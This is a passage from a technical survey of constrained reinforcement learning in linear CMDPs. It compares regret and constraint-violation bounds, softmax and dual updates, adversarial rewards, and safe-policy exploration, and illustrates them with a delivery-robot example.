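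| | $Q_r$(go) = 1.0005 | $Q_r$(go) = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined value of going | 1.0005 | 0.9995 |
| Combined value of waiting | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy action | Go | Wait |
| Maximum of the combined Q-function | 1.0005 | 1 |
| Reward value $V_r$ | 1.0005 | 0 |
| Utility value $V_g$ | 0 | 1 |

The maximum changes by 0.0005, but the reward and utility values each change by about 1. A maximum never changes by more than its inputs do, so a set of functions that approximates every Q-function also gives a set that approximates every V. This is why the covering argument works for LSVI-UCB without a constraint. With a constraint, the maximum applies to the combined Q-function, but the regressions need $V_r$ and $V_g$ separately.

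Near-ties like this one are common because the dual update keeps pushing Y towards weights at which policies tie. The delivery robot's fast and slow starts, for example, tie at Y = 0.4.

The covering number of the utility value functions can be infinite even when only the weight Y varies. Suppose that the states are the numbers s between 0 and 1. Going now has a reward value of s and a utility value of 0, while waiting has a reward value of 0 and a utility value of 1. The greedy agent waits if s is below Y and goes if it is above, so $V_g(s)$ is 1 below Y and 0 above. Any two values of Y then give utility functions that differ by 1 at every state between those values, so no finite set of functions comes close to all of them. With finitely many states the set would be finite, but its size would depend on the number of states, which the linear model is supposed to avoid.

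Estimating only the combined value, whose maximum is well behaved, would give a larger regret bound. The combined signal can be as large as 1 + χ per step, so the confidence bounds and the regret bound would grow by that factor, which is 41 for H = 10 and γ = 0.5. The agent would also have no utility estimate for the dual update, though it could use the utility it collects in each episode.

All this is an obstacle to a proof. It does not show that a greedy agent would learn badly.

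### How the softmax restores a finite cover

In the example with states between 0 and 1, the softmax policy has the utility value

$$V_g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(s-Y)}}.$$

This changes with Y at a rate of at most α/4, so a grid of about α/(8ε) weights is enough to come within ε of every such function. The table uses ε = 0.01, and its second column covers the earlier example of the 0.001 change.

| α | Utility value before and after the change of 0.001 | Most the softmax can lose per step | Grid points | Logarithm |
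|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.499, 0.501 | 0.07 | 125 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.0007 | 12,500 | 9.4 |
| 100,000 | 0, 1 | 0.000007 | 1,250,000 | 14.0 |
| ∞ (greedy) | 0, 1 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

At α = 100,000 the policy switches actions almost as sharply as the greedy one. The proof still works because the confidence bounds depend on the grid's size only through its logarithm, which is less than 10 higher than in the first row.

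The general argument runs the same way. If two combined Q-functions differ by at most ε everywhere, Ghosh and colleagues show that the probabilities in their softmax policies differ by at most 2αε in total. The utility values then differ by at most the difference in $Q_g$ plus 2αεH. To compensate, the approximation has to be about 2αH times finer than for a Q-function alone, which multiplies the logarithm of the covering number by a factor of order log(αH). (The paper's main text puts this logarithm at d log K. The d × d matrix in the bonus makes it d², as in LSVI-UCB, and the paper's bonus, of order dH, is the right size for d².)

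A small α would make the cover smaller still but the policy worse. The softmax is the policy that maximises the average combined value plus 1/α times its entropy, a measure of randomness that is at most log A. So its average is at most log(A)/α below the maximum. Over H steps and K episodes the total loss is at most KH log(A)/α. Ghosh and colleagues choose

$$\alpha=\frac{K\log A}{2(1+\chi+H)},$$

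which makes this loss 2H(1 + χ + H), however long the run. For H = 10, 5 actions and γ = 0.5, the loss is at most 1,020 in total. With a million episodes, α is about 16,000, so the softmax policy differs noticeably from the greedy one only when two actions are within about 0.0003 of each other. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) reuses both this α and the dual step size η for agents that must also learn the features, with a regret of order $K^{3/4}$.

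### The bounds on regret and cumulative violation

The proof has the same outline as OPDOP's, with the small softmax loss in place of the mirror descent inequality. With η = χ/(H√K), and leaving out constants and logarithms, the result is

$$\text{Regret}(K)\lesssim\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\frac{H^2\sqrt K}{\gamma},\qquad \text{Violation}(K)\lesssim\sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

The first term in the regret bound is the bound Jin and colleagues give for LSVI-UCB without a constraint, and the second comes from the dual update. Ghosh and colleagues describe these as the first √T bounds for a model-free CMDP method that needs no simulator. Triple-Q, the earlier method they compare with, had a regret bound of order $T^{0.8}$ and worked only with finitely many states.

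They also claim to improve on OPDOP by a factor of H, but their bound has an extra factor of √d. The comparison uses OPDOP's published bound, which merges two terms. The estimation terms of the two algorithms have the same power of H, so the gain comes from avoiding OPDOP's policy optimisation term. An agent avoids that term by computing a nearly optimal response to Y in a single backward pass.

With d = H = 10, 5 actions, γ = 0.5 and the theorem's value of χ in the second term, the regret bound is about 3,600√K, which falls below HK after about 130,000 episodes. OPDOP's bound takes two million episodes to do so, assuming d is the same in both models, and the bound for LSVI-UCB without a constraint takes 100,000. On these figures, the constraint adds fairly few episodes.

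The larger bonus can also prolong the early phase in which an optimistic utility estimate makes unsafe policies look safe. In the earlier example with b = 6 and d = H = 10, the bound on the average bonus takes about 625,000 episodes to fall to 4, ten times as many as for OPDOP.

The agent can finish a long enough run with no cumulative violation by aiming for a threshold of b + ζ instead of b, where ζ is at least the violation bound divided by K. Mixing the best policy with the Slater policy $\bar\pi$, with weight ζ/γ on $\bar\pi$, gives a policy that meets the tighter threshold and loses at most ζH/γ in reward per episode. Over K episodes, this adds about H/γ times √(d³H⁴K) to the regret bound, so its order in K is unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues describe the increase as one extra factor of H.

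The result requires a very large K because the tighter problem must keep some slack, so ζ has to be well below γ. If ζ can be as large as half of γ, then for d = H = 10 and γ = 0.5 the result requires about 160 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. It also applies only to the cumulative violation.

Their one experiment is a small scheduling problem. The agent starts each episode with 9 jobs and at each of 10 steps sends either two jobs or none to a machine, which usually finishes both but sometimes only one or neither. Sending jobs costs more in the middle of the episode, and the constraint requires that on average at most one job is left at the end. Over 200,000 episodes, the regret grew roughly like √K. The cumulative violation went up and down, which they attribute to oscillations in the dual variable. The problem has 10 states, 2 actions and one feature for each state-action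 pair, so d = 20. It therefore does not test the method on the large state spaces it is meant for.

### From cumulative to hard violation

These oscillations can be much faster than OPDOP's. Suppose again that the delivery robot uses exact values, with b = 1.8 and γ = 0.2. In a run of a million episodes, α is about 15,000, so the robot nearly always starts fast when Y is below 0.4 and slow when Y is above it. The policy switches between the two in a cycle of about five episodes, roughly two of which are unsafe. The cumulative violation hardly grows, but the hard violation grows by about 0.11 per episode and reaches about 110,000 by the end.

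In a run of 10,000 episodes, α is only about 150, and the same robot's probability of a fast start settles at the optimal value of 0.4. In the longer run, a softer policy with α = √K = 1,000 would also bring the probability to about 0.4, and the hard violation would stop growing at about 40. The regret bound would still be of order √K, since the total softmax loss would be H√K·log A. Softening the policy in this way resembles the regularisation that Müller and colleagues add to damp such swings. However, this calculation uses exact values for one robot, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for an agent that has to learn those values.

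In *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024) have the agent search for a suitable dual variable within every episode instead of adjusting the old one afterwards. Both the regret and the hard violation are then of order √(d³H⁴K).

If the search finds a Y at which the agent's utility estimate is at least b, the policy can be unsafe only by as much as the estimate is too high. These errors are at most the bonuses, which are never negative, so a bound on the sum of the bonuses also bounds the hard violation. This argument doesn't rely on safe episodes to offset unsafe ones.

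The softmax also helps the search because it makes the utility change continuously with Y. A greedy robot can be safe only by always starting slow, unless it breaks the tie at Y = 0.4 in just the right proportion. With a softmax and α = 15,000, the robot's utility is exactly 1.8 when Y is about 0.40005.

According to Kitamura and colleagues, the 2024 algorithm needs on the order of $K^H$ computational steps, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps. The 2024 result therefore shows that the data are sufficient for low hard violation but gives no practical way to achieve it. The 2022 algorithm is practical but allows cancellation.

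*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation*, a 2026 paper presented at ICML, closes this gap with an efficient model-free algorithm called APMPO. Its guarantees do not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The algorithm nearly matches the best possible rate if a safety margin exists, and its rate is weaker but still sublinear without that assumption. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, list what appears to be the same algorithm, by Peng and colleagues, with rates of √K and $K^{3/4}$ for the two cases.

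Yu, Wei and Lee go further with an efficient method that needs no Slater condition and has a bound of

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\sqrt{dH^5K}+d^3H^4\big)$$

for both regret and hard violation. They designed it for rewards and constraints that change between episodes, and fixed ones are a special case. Their main theorems assume that the agent sees the whole reward and utility functions after each episode. The last term in the bound matters for short runs. With d = H = 10 it is 10 million, and the bound falls below HK only after about 1.5 million episodes.

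### The dependence on d and H

None of these results improves on the factor $d^{1.5}H^2$ from 2022. Ghosh and colleagues left open whether either exponent could be reduced, and Yu, Wei and Lee also leave this to future work. The known lower bound for linear MDPs, $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, also applies to linear CMDPs, because a linear MDP can be treated as a linear CMDP with a constraint that every policy satisfies. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, which is 10 when $d = H = 10$.

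Yu et al. have already reached √(d²H³K) in the linear mixture model with weighted regression. In a linear CMDP, the agent's changing utility functions make it hard to use the method that He et al. used to remove the √d.

A simulator makes the problem easier because the agent can query any state and action as often as it likes, so it can draw fresh next states for each new value function instead of reusing old ones. In a master's thesis on discounted linear CMDPs, Liu proves that with a simulator, a number of samples proportional to d²/ε² is enough to find a policy within ε of the best one, if small constraint violations are allowed. The 2022 algorithm has to explore, and its bounds translate into about d³H⁴/ε² episodes before a randomly drawn past policy is, on average, within ε in both reward and utility. The two settings differ too much to compare the other factors, but the extra factor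 of d in the second bound corresponds to the √d in the regret bound.

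## What changes when rewards vary between episodes?

So far, the reward function has been the same in every episode, but in practice it may change. For example, a delivery robot's customers may value speed on busy mornings and dislike an early doorbell on quiet ones. Theorists assume adversarial rewards to cover such changes without modelling them. Before each episode $k$, an adversary picks any reward function $r^k$, and the agent chooses its policy without seeing it. Under full-information feedback, the agent then learns the whole function, including the rewards for actions it did not take. The transition probabilities stay fixed and unknown.

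The agent competes with the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\left(V^{\pi^*}_{r^k,1}(s_1)-V^{\pi^k}_{r^k,1}(s_1)\right),$$

where π\* earns the highest total reward over all K episodes among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

### Why the fixed-reward methods fail

Suppose busy and quiet mornings alternate. On busy mornings the robot's rewards are as before, so a fast start is worth 1.6 and a slow one 1.4. On quiet mornings a fast first delivery earns only 0.2, so a fast start is worth 0.8, while a slow one is still worth 1.4. The best single safe policy is to start slow every morning, which earns 1.4 each time.

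The value iteration of Ghosh and colleagues computes its policy from only the latest Q-functions. If the robot did this with the latest rewards and Y = 0, it would start fast after every busy morning and slow after every quiet one. This would be the wrong choice every time and earn 1.1 per morning on average, so its regret would grow by 0.3 per episode. OPDOP's policy depends on the sum of all past Q-functions, which favours a slow start here, so its policy update still makes sense, but its proof no longer holds.

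That proof bounds the regret plus Y times the summed shortfall in utility, and relies on strong duality to limit how much an unsafe policy can gain. When rewards change, the agent can also earn more by changing its policy to suit each episode. Suppose the robot starts fast with probability 0.81 on busy mornings and never on quiet ones. Its utility averages 1.7975, which is 0.0025 below the threshold of 1.8, but it earns 0.081 more per morning than the best single safe policy. Even with Y at the cap of 20, the combined total changes by 20 × 0.0025 − 0.081 = −0.031 per episode, so an upper bound on this total cannot rule out a violation that grows in proportion to K.

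Strong duality holds within each episode for the policy that is best under that episode's rewards. But Yu, Bae and Lee point out that competing with each episode's best policy would require the agent to know the rewards in advance.

### Drift analysis and the regularised dual update

Yu, Bae and Lee replace the duality argument with a drift analysis in both their linear CMDP paper and their linear mixture CMDP paper. Each episode adds η times the estimated shortfall to the dual variable Y. If Y starts at zero and has no cap, the summed shortfall is at most $Y^{K+1}/\eta$, so a small final Y means a small violation, however negative the regret is.

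It remains to show that Y stays small. In the mixture paper, the main inequality is

$$\frac{(Y^{k+1})^2-(Y^k)^2}{2}\le-\eta\gamma\,Y^k+C+\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\Big(\mathcal D(\tilde\pi^k)-\mathcal D(\pi^{k+1})\Big).$$

Here C is a small constant, $\tilde\pi^k$ is the policy after mixing with the uniform one, and $\mathcal D(\pi)$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Slater policy and π, summed over the steps of an episode. The first term on the right reduces Y, and does so more strongly when Y is larger. This term arises because a large Y makes the policy update favour utility, and because at least one policy exceeds the threshold by γ.

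The divergences account for the time the policy needs to change. If the policy has almost stopped choosing the Slater policy's actions, $\mathcal D$ can be arbitrarily large, and Y can keep rising for a long time before the policy recovers. Mixing prevents this by limiting the divergence to log(A/θ) per step, which is about 15 for 5 actions and θ = 10⁻⁶.

The drift argument also needs a change to the dual update. In the linear CMDP paper, it becomes

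$$Y^{k+1}=\Big[(1-4\alpha\eta H^3)\,Y^k+\eta\big(b-V^k_{g,1}(s_1)-4\alpha H^3-4\theta H^2\big)\Big]_+ .$$

The extra terms pull Y towards zero. In convex optimisation, the corresponding update includes a correction for the latest change in the decision. Here the decision is a policy, and the correction depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the agent subtracts an upper bound on it. One reweighting changes the action probabilities in a state by at most 2αH(1 + Y) in total, and mixing changes them by at most 2θ. Multiplying by 2H, the largest size of a Q-estimate, and summing over H steps gives the upper bound 4αH³(1 + Y) + 4θH².

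This has the same effect as slightly lowering the threshold. With H = 10 and the paper's settings for a million episodes, the reduction is about 0.013(1 + Y). The mixture algorithm, PD-POWERS, uses the same form with smaller constants. The agent doesn't need to know γ for either update, but it does need γ to set the cap in OPDOP.

### Why mixing is costly in a linear CMDP

In a linear CMDP, a policy built on the sum of all past Q-functions would normally need far too large a cover, partly because a sum of Q-estimates each capped at H does not simplify. Yu, Bae and Lee avoid the cap with feature contraction, which Cassel and Rosenberg developed for linear MDPs without constraints. It multiplies φ(s,a) by a factor that is close to 1 where the agent has plenty of data and close to 0 where it has little. The paper uses losses instead of rewards, so shrinking a feature makes the estimate more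 optimistic.

The factor and the matrix in the bonus change only when the determinant of some data matrix has doubled, much like the rare updates in LSVI-UCB++. The agent then also resets its policy to uniform and Y to zero. Between resets, every Q-estimate is a linear function of the same contracted features plus a bonus of the same shape. The sum of these estimates also has this form, however many there are, so a softmax policy built on the sum needs only about d² parameters.

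Mixing destroys this simple form. Let $S_1$ be the sum of the weighted Q-functions before a mixing step and $S_2$ the sum after it. Without mixing, the policy would be proportional to $e^{\alpha(S_1+S_2)}$. With mixing, it is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\left[(1-\theta)\,\frac{e^{\alpha S_1(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha S_1(s,a')}}+\frac{\theta}{A}\right]e^{\alpha S_2(s,a)} .$$

After one mixing step, the policy is a weighted sum of two exponentials, and the weights vary with the state. After n mixing steps there are n + 1 exponentials, each with its own sum of Q-functions, so the policy has about nd² parameters.

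The parameters must also be more precise. An error in the policy can grow by a factor of c from one mixing step to the next, and so by up to $c^n$ after n steps. The grid of parameter values therefore has to be finer by a factor of $c^n$, which multiplies the logarithm of the covering number by another factor of order n. The logarithm is then of order n²d², compared with d² for a plain softmax.

If the agent mixed in every episode, n would equal K and the bonus would be proportional to K. The regret bound would then grow like $K^{1.5}$, which is worse than the trivial bound HK. The paper's remedy is periodic mixing, with one mixing step every $K^B$ episodes. A longer period reduces n to $K^{1-B}$, but Y can rise further between mixing steps. The table shows how the two resulting error terms depend on K, omitting all other factors.

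| Mixing period | Mixing steps in a million episodes | Error from the covering number | Violation from the growth of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | $K$ | $K^{1/2}$ |
| $K^{2/3}$ | 100 | $K^{5/6}$ | $K^{2/3}$ |
| $K^{3/4}$ | 32 | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |
| $K^{9/10}$ | 4 | $K^{3/5}$ | $K^{9/10}$ |

The best compromise is a period of $K^{3/4}$, which gives regret and cumulative violation of order $K^{3/4}$. This was the first sublinear guarantee for linear CMDPs with adversarial rewards. The utility may be random, as long as its distribution stays fixed. The agent observes the utility only for the state-action pairs it visits.

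The other factors in the bounds are large. For example, the violation bound contains the term $dH^5K^{3/4}/\gamma$, which is two million times $K^{3/4}$ when $d = H = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

### The job-scheduling experiment

Yu, Bae and Lee tested their algorithm on a version of Ghosh and colleagues' job-scheduling problem, in 10 runs of 100,000 episodes each. The agent still decides at each step whether to process jobs or idle, but the constraint now amounts to finishing at least 8.8 of the 9 jobs on average. Each episode uses one of two loss functions, and the probability of the second rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 over the run.

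The regret grew sublinearly. The cumulative violation rose quickly at first, then fell and reached zero after about 45,000 episodes.

This is a weak test of the theory. The losses come from a slowly drifting random draw rather than an adversary. Under both loss functions defined in the appendix, processing has a lower loss than idling at every step, and it is also better for the constraint. Always processing is therefore optimal in every episode, so the agent never has to give up reward for safety or adapt to a change. The runs also used a step size α about 5,600 times larger than the theorem's.

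### Mixing in every episode in a linear mixture CMDP

PD-POWERS can mix in every episode because value-targeted regression needs no covering number, however complicated the policy is. It combines OPDOP's policy update with the regularised dual update, and uses variance-weighted regression for both reward and utility. Yu, Bae and Lee prove that

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{dH^4K}+\sqrt{d^2H^3K}+\frac{H^5\sqrt K}{\gamma^2}\Big),$$

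$$\text{Violation}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{dH^4K}+\sqrt{d^2H^3K}+\frac{H^3\sqrt K}{\gamma}\Big).$$

The paper summarises both bounds as √(d²H³K), which matches the known lower bound on regret for the unconstrained problem. This summary assumes, as the paper's comparison table does, that d is at least of order $H^{3.5}/\gamma^2$. The theorem also requires K ≥ d³H³. For H = 10 and γ = 0.5, the smallest such d is about 12,600, ignoring the logarithmic factor, and K must then be at least about 2 × 10¹⁵.

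With d = H = 10 and the same γ, the regret bound is about 400,000√K, nearly all of it from the last term. The drift analysis bounds Y only by order H²/γ, while OPDOP caps it at 2H/γ. The part of the regret bound that comes from the policy updates grows with Y², so the looser limit increases that part by a factor of order H².

The method also assumes a finite state space and a fixed utility function that the agent knows from the start. The paper says the method extends to several unknown random utilities if they are linear in known features. The running time may depend on the number of states unless the agent has a fast way to compute the sums over next states.

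In 20 runs of 2,000 episodes on a small test problem, PD-POWERS did better overall than a random policy, a version of itself with unweighted regression, and the periodic-mixing algorithm for linear CMDPs. The comparison with the unweighted version is the most informative because the two differ only in the regression.

### Removing the mixing step

The two papers left a gap of $K^{1/4}$ between the bounds for the two models. Yu, Bae and Lee suspected that better bounds were possible for linear CMDPs if the dual variable could be controlled without mixing. Leaving out the mixing step is not enough. The divergences in the drift inequality would then cancel when summed over the whole run, but this limits only the final value of $Y$. The regret bound needs a limit on $Y$ in every episode, and the obvious one, of order $\sqrt{K}$, gives a regret bound that is linear in $K$.

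In October 2026, Yu, Wei and Lee closed the gap with a different dual update. The agent keeps a proxy variable Z and computes Y from it:

$$Z^{k+1}=Z^k+b-V^k_{g,1}(s_1)-R^k,\qquad Y^{k+1}=\min\{\kappa e^{\kappa Z^{k+1}},\,K^8\}.$$

The rate κ is at most of order 1/√K. The regulariser $R^k$ is a small constant plus a multiple of $Y^k/\sqrt{\sum_{\tau\le k}(Y^\tau)^2}$, so it depends on how large the current weight is compared with earlier ones.

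The proof starts from a bound on the policy's performance under the changing weights:

$$\text{Regret}(K)+\sum_k Y^k\big(b-V^k_{g,1}(s_1)\big)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt K+\sqrt{\sum_k (Y^k)^2}.$$

The last term could be large, but the sum of $Y^kR^k$ is large enough to cancel it. Up to constants and logarithms, what remains is

$$\text{Regret}(K)+e^{\kappa Z^{K+1}}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt K .$$

The regret bound follows because the exponential is positive. The violation is difficult to bound because the regret might again be very negative, as it was for the robot with good timing. But regret is never below −HK, so the exponential is at most about HK. Taking logarithms shows that Z is at most about log(HK)/κ, which grows like √K up to logarithmic factors. The cumulative violation is at most Z plus the sum of the regularisers and the estimation errors, which are also of order √K.

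The argument does not rely on a Slater policy, so the bounds do not depend on γ. The policy update also avoids the divergences. In each episode, the agent computes a softmax of the sum of its past weighted Q-functions, starting from the uniform policy rather than its last one. The step size shrinks as the weights grow. This method is called adaptive follow-the-regularised-leader. Its error term depends on log A, whereas the error term of the corresponding adaptive mirror descent depends on the largest divergence between two policies, which is infinite.

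Without mixing, the policy remains a single softmax, and the logarithm of the covering number is of order d². Y is capped at $K^8$ because an exponential weight could otherwise be so large that its logarithm, which enters the covering bound, would be of order K. The proof shows that, with high probability, Y never reaches the cap once K exceeds a modest minimum.

The algorithm also allows the constraint to change between episodes. The benchmark is then the best single policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode, and at least one such policy must exist. A benchmark that only had to satisfy the constraint on average would be too demanding, because Mannor and colleagues had already shown that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear against it.

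For hard violation, Yu, Wei and Lee make two changes. The proxy Z adds only positive estimated shortfalls, so safe episodes no longer offset unsafe ones. The policy update gives an episode weight Y if its estimated utility was below the threshold b, and zero otherwise. For example, with b = 1.8 and Y = 5, an episode with an estimated utility of 1.7 has weight 5, and one with 1.9 has weight 0. According to the paper's statement on AI use, a generative AI tool suggested this switching rule. The bound is the same as for cumulative violation.

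### Was the gap due to the model?

The gap between $K^{3/4}$ and √K came from the method, not the linear model, since the new algorithm reaches √K with the same kind of dynamics, under a stricter notion of violation and without the Slater condition. Because the algorithm changed along with the proof, this result does not show that periodic mixing can reach √K. The feedback also differs, as the main theorems assume that the agent sees the whole utility function after each episode. Yu, Wei and Lee say that a few modifications would handle fixed random utilities observed only along the agent's path.

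The table gives the number of episodes after which each bound falls below HK, for d = H = 10 and γ = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. As before, using the same d in both models does not mean that they describe the same environment.

| Algorithm | Model | Regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic mixing | Linear | 10¹³ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| PD-POWERS | Mixture | 2 × 10⁹ | 10⁶ (the theorem's minimum K) |
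| Proxy dual update | Linear | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁶ |

PD-POWERS still has smaller exponents of d and H, which matters when d is very large, but the linear CMDP algorithm now has the better regret bound for a small problem like this one. The linear CMDP algorithm's dual update may well also work in linear mixture MDPs, where there is no covering number to control.

With the theorem's parameters, d = H = 10 and 5 actions, the regulariser exceeds 10 whenever Z is close to zero in any run shorter than about 380 million episodes. The shortfall in one episode is at most 10, so Z never rises above zero and Y never exceeds its starting value of about one millionth. The agent would therefore practically ignore the constraint throughout such a run. The guarantee still holds, but only because its constants make it trivial at that length.

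The experiment in the paper therefore uses much smaller constants. The agent moves along a chain of states for 10 steps and chooses four signs at each step. The reward alternates every 10 episodes between favouring plus signs and favouring minus signs, while the utility always favours plus signs. This tests adaptation and the conflict between reward and safety better than the job-scheduling problem does. Over 5,000 episodes and five random seeds, the new algorithm ended with lower regret and cumulative violation than periodic mixing, for which both grew almost linearly. But the problem has only 12 states, and the parameters are outside the range the theorem covers.

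All three algorithms need the whole reward function after each episode. A robot that observes only the rewards from its own deliveries does not have this information, and Yu, Wei and Lee leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

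## What does a known safe policy make possible?

All the learning methods so far allow some unsafe episodes, and the best of them limit the hard violation to order √K. Episode-wise safety requires every episode to be safe. No agent can guarantee this without prior information about safety, which a known safe policy provides.

The agent receives a known safe policy $\pi^{\text{sf}}$ at the start and can deploy it whenever it is unsure about every other policy. A Slater policy, by contrast, only has to exist, and the agent may never find out which policy it is. The expected utility of $\pi^{\text{sf}}$ is at least b + ξ for a known margin ξ > 0, and ξ ≤ γ, where γ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. With b = 1.8, the delivery robot's slow start has the largest possible margin, so γ = 0.2. If the robot instead receives a policy that starts fast on one morning in five, ξ is 0.1.

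*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies both assumptions in CMDPs with finitely many states. If a policy with a positive margin exists but the agent does not know it, the paper's algorithm keeps the hard violation below a constant, however long the run. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives this constant as order 1/γ⁴, ignoring other factors. If the agent knows such a policy, the violation is zero.

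### Optimism about reward, pessimism about utility

The usual way to use a safe policy is to solve, in every episode,

$$\max_\pi\; \overline V^{\pi}_{r}(s_1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline V^{\pi}_{g}(s_1)\ge b,$$

where the bar above marks an optimistic estimate and the bar below a pessimistic one. A policy that passes the pessimistic test is safe, and optimism about reward makes the agent explore among the policies that pass. OPDOP and the algorithms based on LSVI-UCB are optimistic about utility as well, which is why they can deploy unsafe policies.

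Tao Liu and colleagues introduced this approach for finite CMDPs in 2021 with OptPess-LP, and Archana Bura and colleagues followed in 2022 with DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration). According to Kitamura and colleagues, both methods deploy the safe policy until the problem above has a solution, then solve it by linear programming. DOPE also searches over all transition models that fit the data and picks the most favourable one. It subtracts a bonus from the utility to keep this safe.

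This search requires solving the larger of the two linear programmes described in the first section. With 100 states, 3 actions and 4 steps, it has 120,000 variables and even more constraints. Kitamura and colleagues calculate that the constraint matrices would need at least 10¹⁰ entries, which they consider intractable. Their count overstates the difficulty at this size, because nearly all the entries are zero and a solver doesn't have to store them. With a million states, however, the method is infeasible.

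### The mixture-policy argument

The best safe policy π\* often meets the threshold exactly, so any pessimism excludes it, and the usual optimism-based argument for bounding regret no longer works.

The remedy is to compare the agent with a mixture of π\* and the safe policy. Let $p_k(\pi)$ be the most by which the pessimistic estimate for π can fall below the truth in episode k. In a linear CMDP this is the expected total of twice the bonus,

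$$p_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H 2C\,\|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big],$$

with C of order dH. Now consider playing π\* for a whole episode with probability m and the safe policy otherwise. Both the utility and $p_k$ are expected totals, so the mixture's values are weighted averages. Since π\* has a utility of at least b, the mixture passes the pessimistic test if

$$(1-m)\big(\xi-p_k(\pi^{\text{sf}})\big)\;\ge\; m\,p_k(\pi^*).$$

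Suppose the agent already knows the safe policy well enough that $p_k(\pi^{\text{sf}})\le\xi/2$. Then the condition holds for

$$m=\frac{\xi}{\xi+2p_k(\pi^*)}.$$

With ξ = 0.2 and $p_k(\pi^*)=0.1$, the mixing weight is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The mixture's margin is at least half of 0.2, or 0.1. Its pessimism is at most half of 0.1 plus half of 0.1, also 0.1, so the mixture barely passes.

For the delivery robot, π\* starts fast with probability 0.4 and earns 1.48, while the safe policy always starts slow and earns 1.4. The table shows how the mixture approaches π\* as the robot learns.

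| Pessimism for π\* | Mixing weight m | Reward lost against π\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

In general, the loss is (1 − m) times the difference in reward between π\* and the safe policy. This loss is at most $2Hp_k(\pi^*)/\xi$, which is why the regret bounds contain the factor 1/ξ.

This does not yet bound the regret, because $p_k(\pi^*)$ may stay large if the agent rarely visits the states that π\* visits. The agent therefore adds a second bonus to the reward, 2H/ξ times as large as the pessimism. The mixture visits the states of π\* with weight m, so its second bonus is at least $(2H/\xi)\,m\,p_k(\pi^*)$, which equals (1 − m)H and offsets the loss from mixing. The mixture then looks at least as good as π\* and also passes the test, so the policy the agent chooses must look at least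 as good as the mixture. Any remaining error is therefore a sum of bonuses at states the agent actually visits.

This second bonus can be far larger than necessary. For the robot, the difference in reward between the two policies is only 0.08, so a bonus of 0.8 times the pessimism would be enough. If the difference is unknown, the bonus has to allow for one as large as H = 2, which takes 20 times the pessimism.

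The agent never has to compute the mixture, which appears only in the proof. S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues for a known safe policy, does mix policies in practice. If the pessimistic utility u of its preferred policy is below b, it deploys the safe policy for the whole episode with probability (b − u)/(b + ξ − u). For example, if u = 1.4, b = 1.8 and ξ = 0.2, this probability is 2/3, and the expected utility is at least (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·1.4 = 1.8. S-OPS can thus try a policy before it knows that the policy is safe. However, the safety guarantee applies to the expected utility over the random choice, so the policy it plays in a given episode may be unsafe.

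### One episode of OPSE-LCMDP

Kitamura and colleagues brought episode-wise safety to linear CMDPs with an algorithm called OPSE-LCMDP (Optimistic-Pessimistic Softmax Exploration for Linear CMDPs). They describe it as the first to combine this kind of safety with sublinear regret in the linear model. Instead of solving the optimistic-pessimistic problem directly, the agent considers a family of policies with a single parameter, the weight Y:

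$$\pi^{Y}_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\alpha\big(\overline Q_{r,h}+\overline Q_{\dagger,h}+Y\,\underline Q_{g,h}\big)(s,a)\Big).$$

The first Q-function estimates the reward optimistically, the second estimates the total extra bonus, and the third estimates the utility pessimistically. For a fixed Y, the agent computes all three in one pass from the last step to the first. Increasing Y shifts the policy's priority from reward and exploration to safety. As in the value iteration of Ghosh and colleagues, the policy is a softmax because a greedy policy would make the covering number too large.

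In each episode the agent does the following:

1. It sets Y to its highest permitted value and computes the policy. If even this policy's pessimistic utility is below b, it deploys the safe policy.
2. Otherwise it tries Y = 0. If that policy passes the pessimistic test, it deploys it.
3. Otherwise it searches between the two values by bisection. It tries the midpoint, moves the upper end there if the policy passes and the lower end if it fails, and repeats. At the end it deploys the policy at the upper end.

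Every policy the agent deploys is either the known safe policy or one that has passed the pessimistic test. With high probability, all the pessimistic estimates lie below the true utilities throughout the run, so every deployed policy is safe.

The highest permitted weight Y is of order dH⁴/ξ², which is 400,000 for d = H = 10 and ξ = 0.5. OPDOP's cap for the same margin is 40. The cap is higher here because Y must be large enough to offset the extra bonus, which is very large.

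### Why clipping rules out the usual duality argument

An ordinary Lagrangian method would rely on strong duality, which holds because true values are linear in the occupancy measure. The agent's estimates are not linear because the agent clips each regression prediction to the possible range. Without clipping, the regression can predict a negative utility, or one higher than the remaining steps allow, and such errors could grow as they pass back through the episode.

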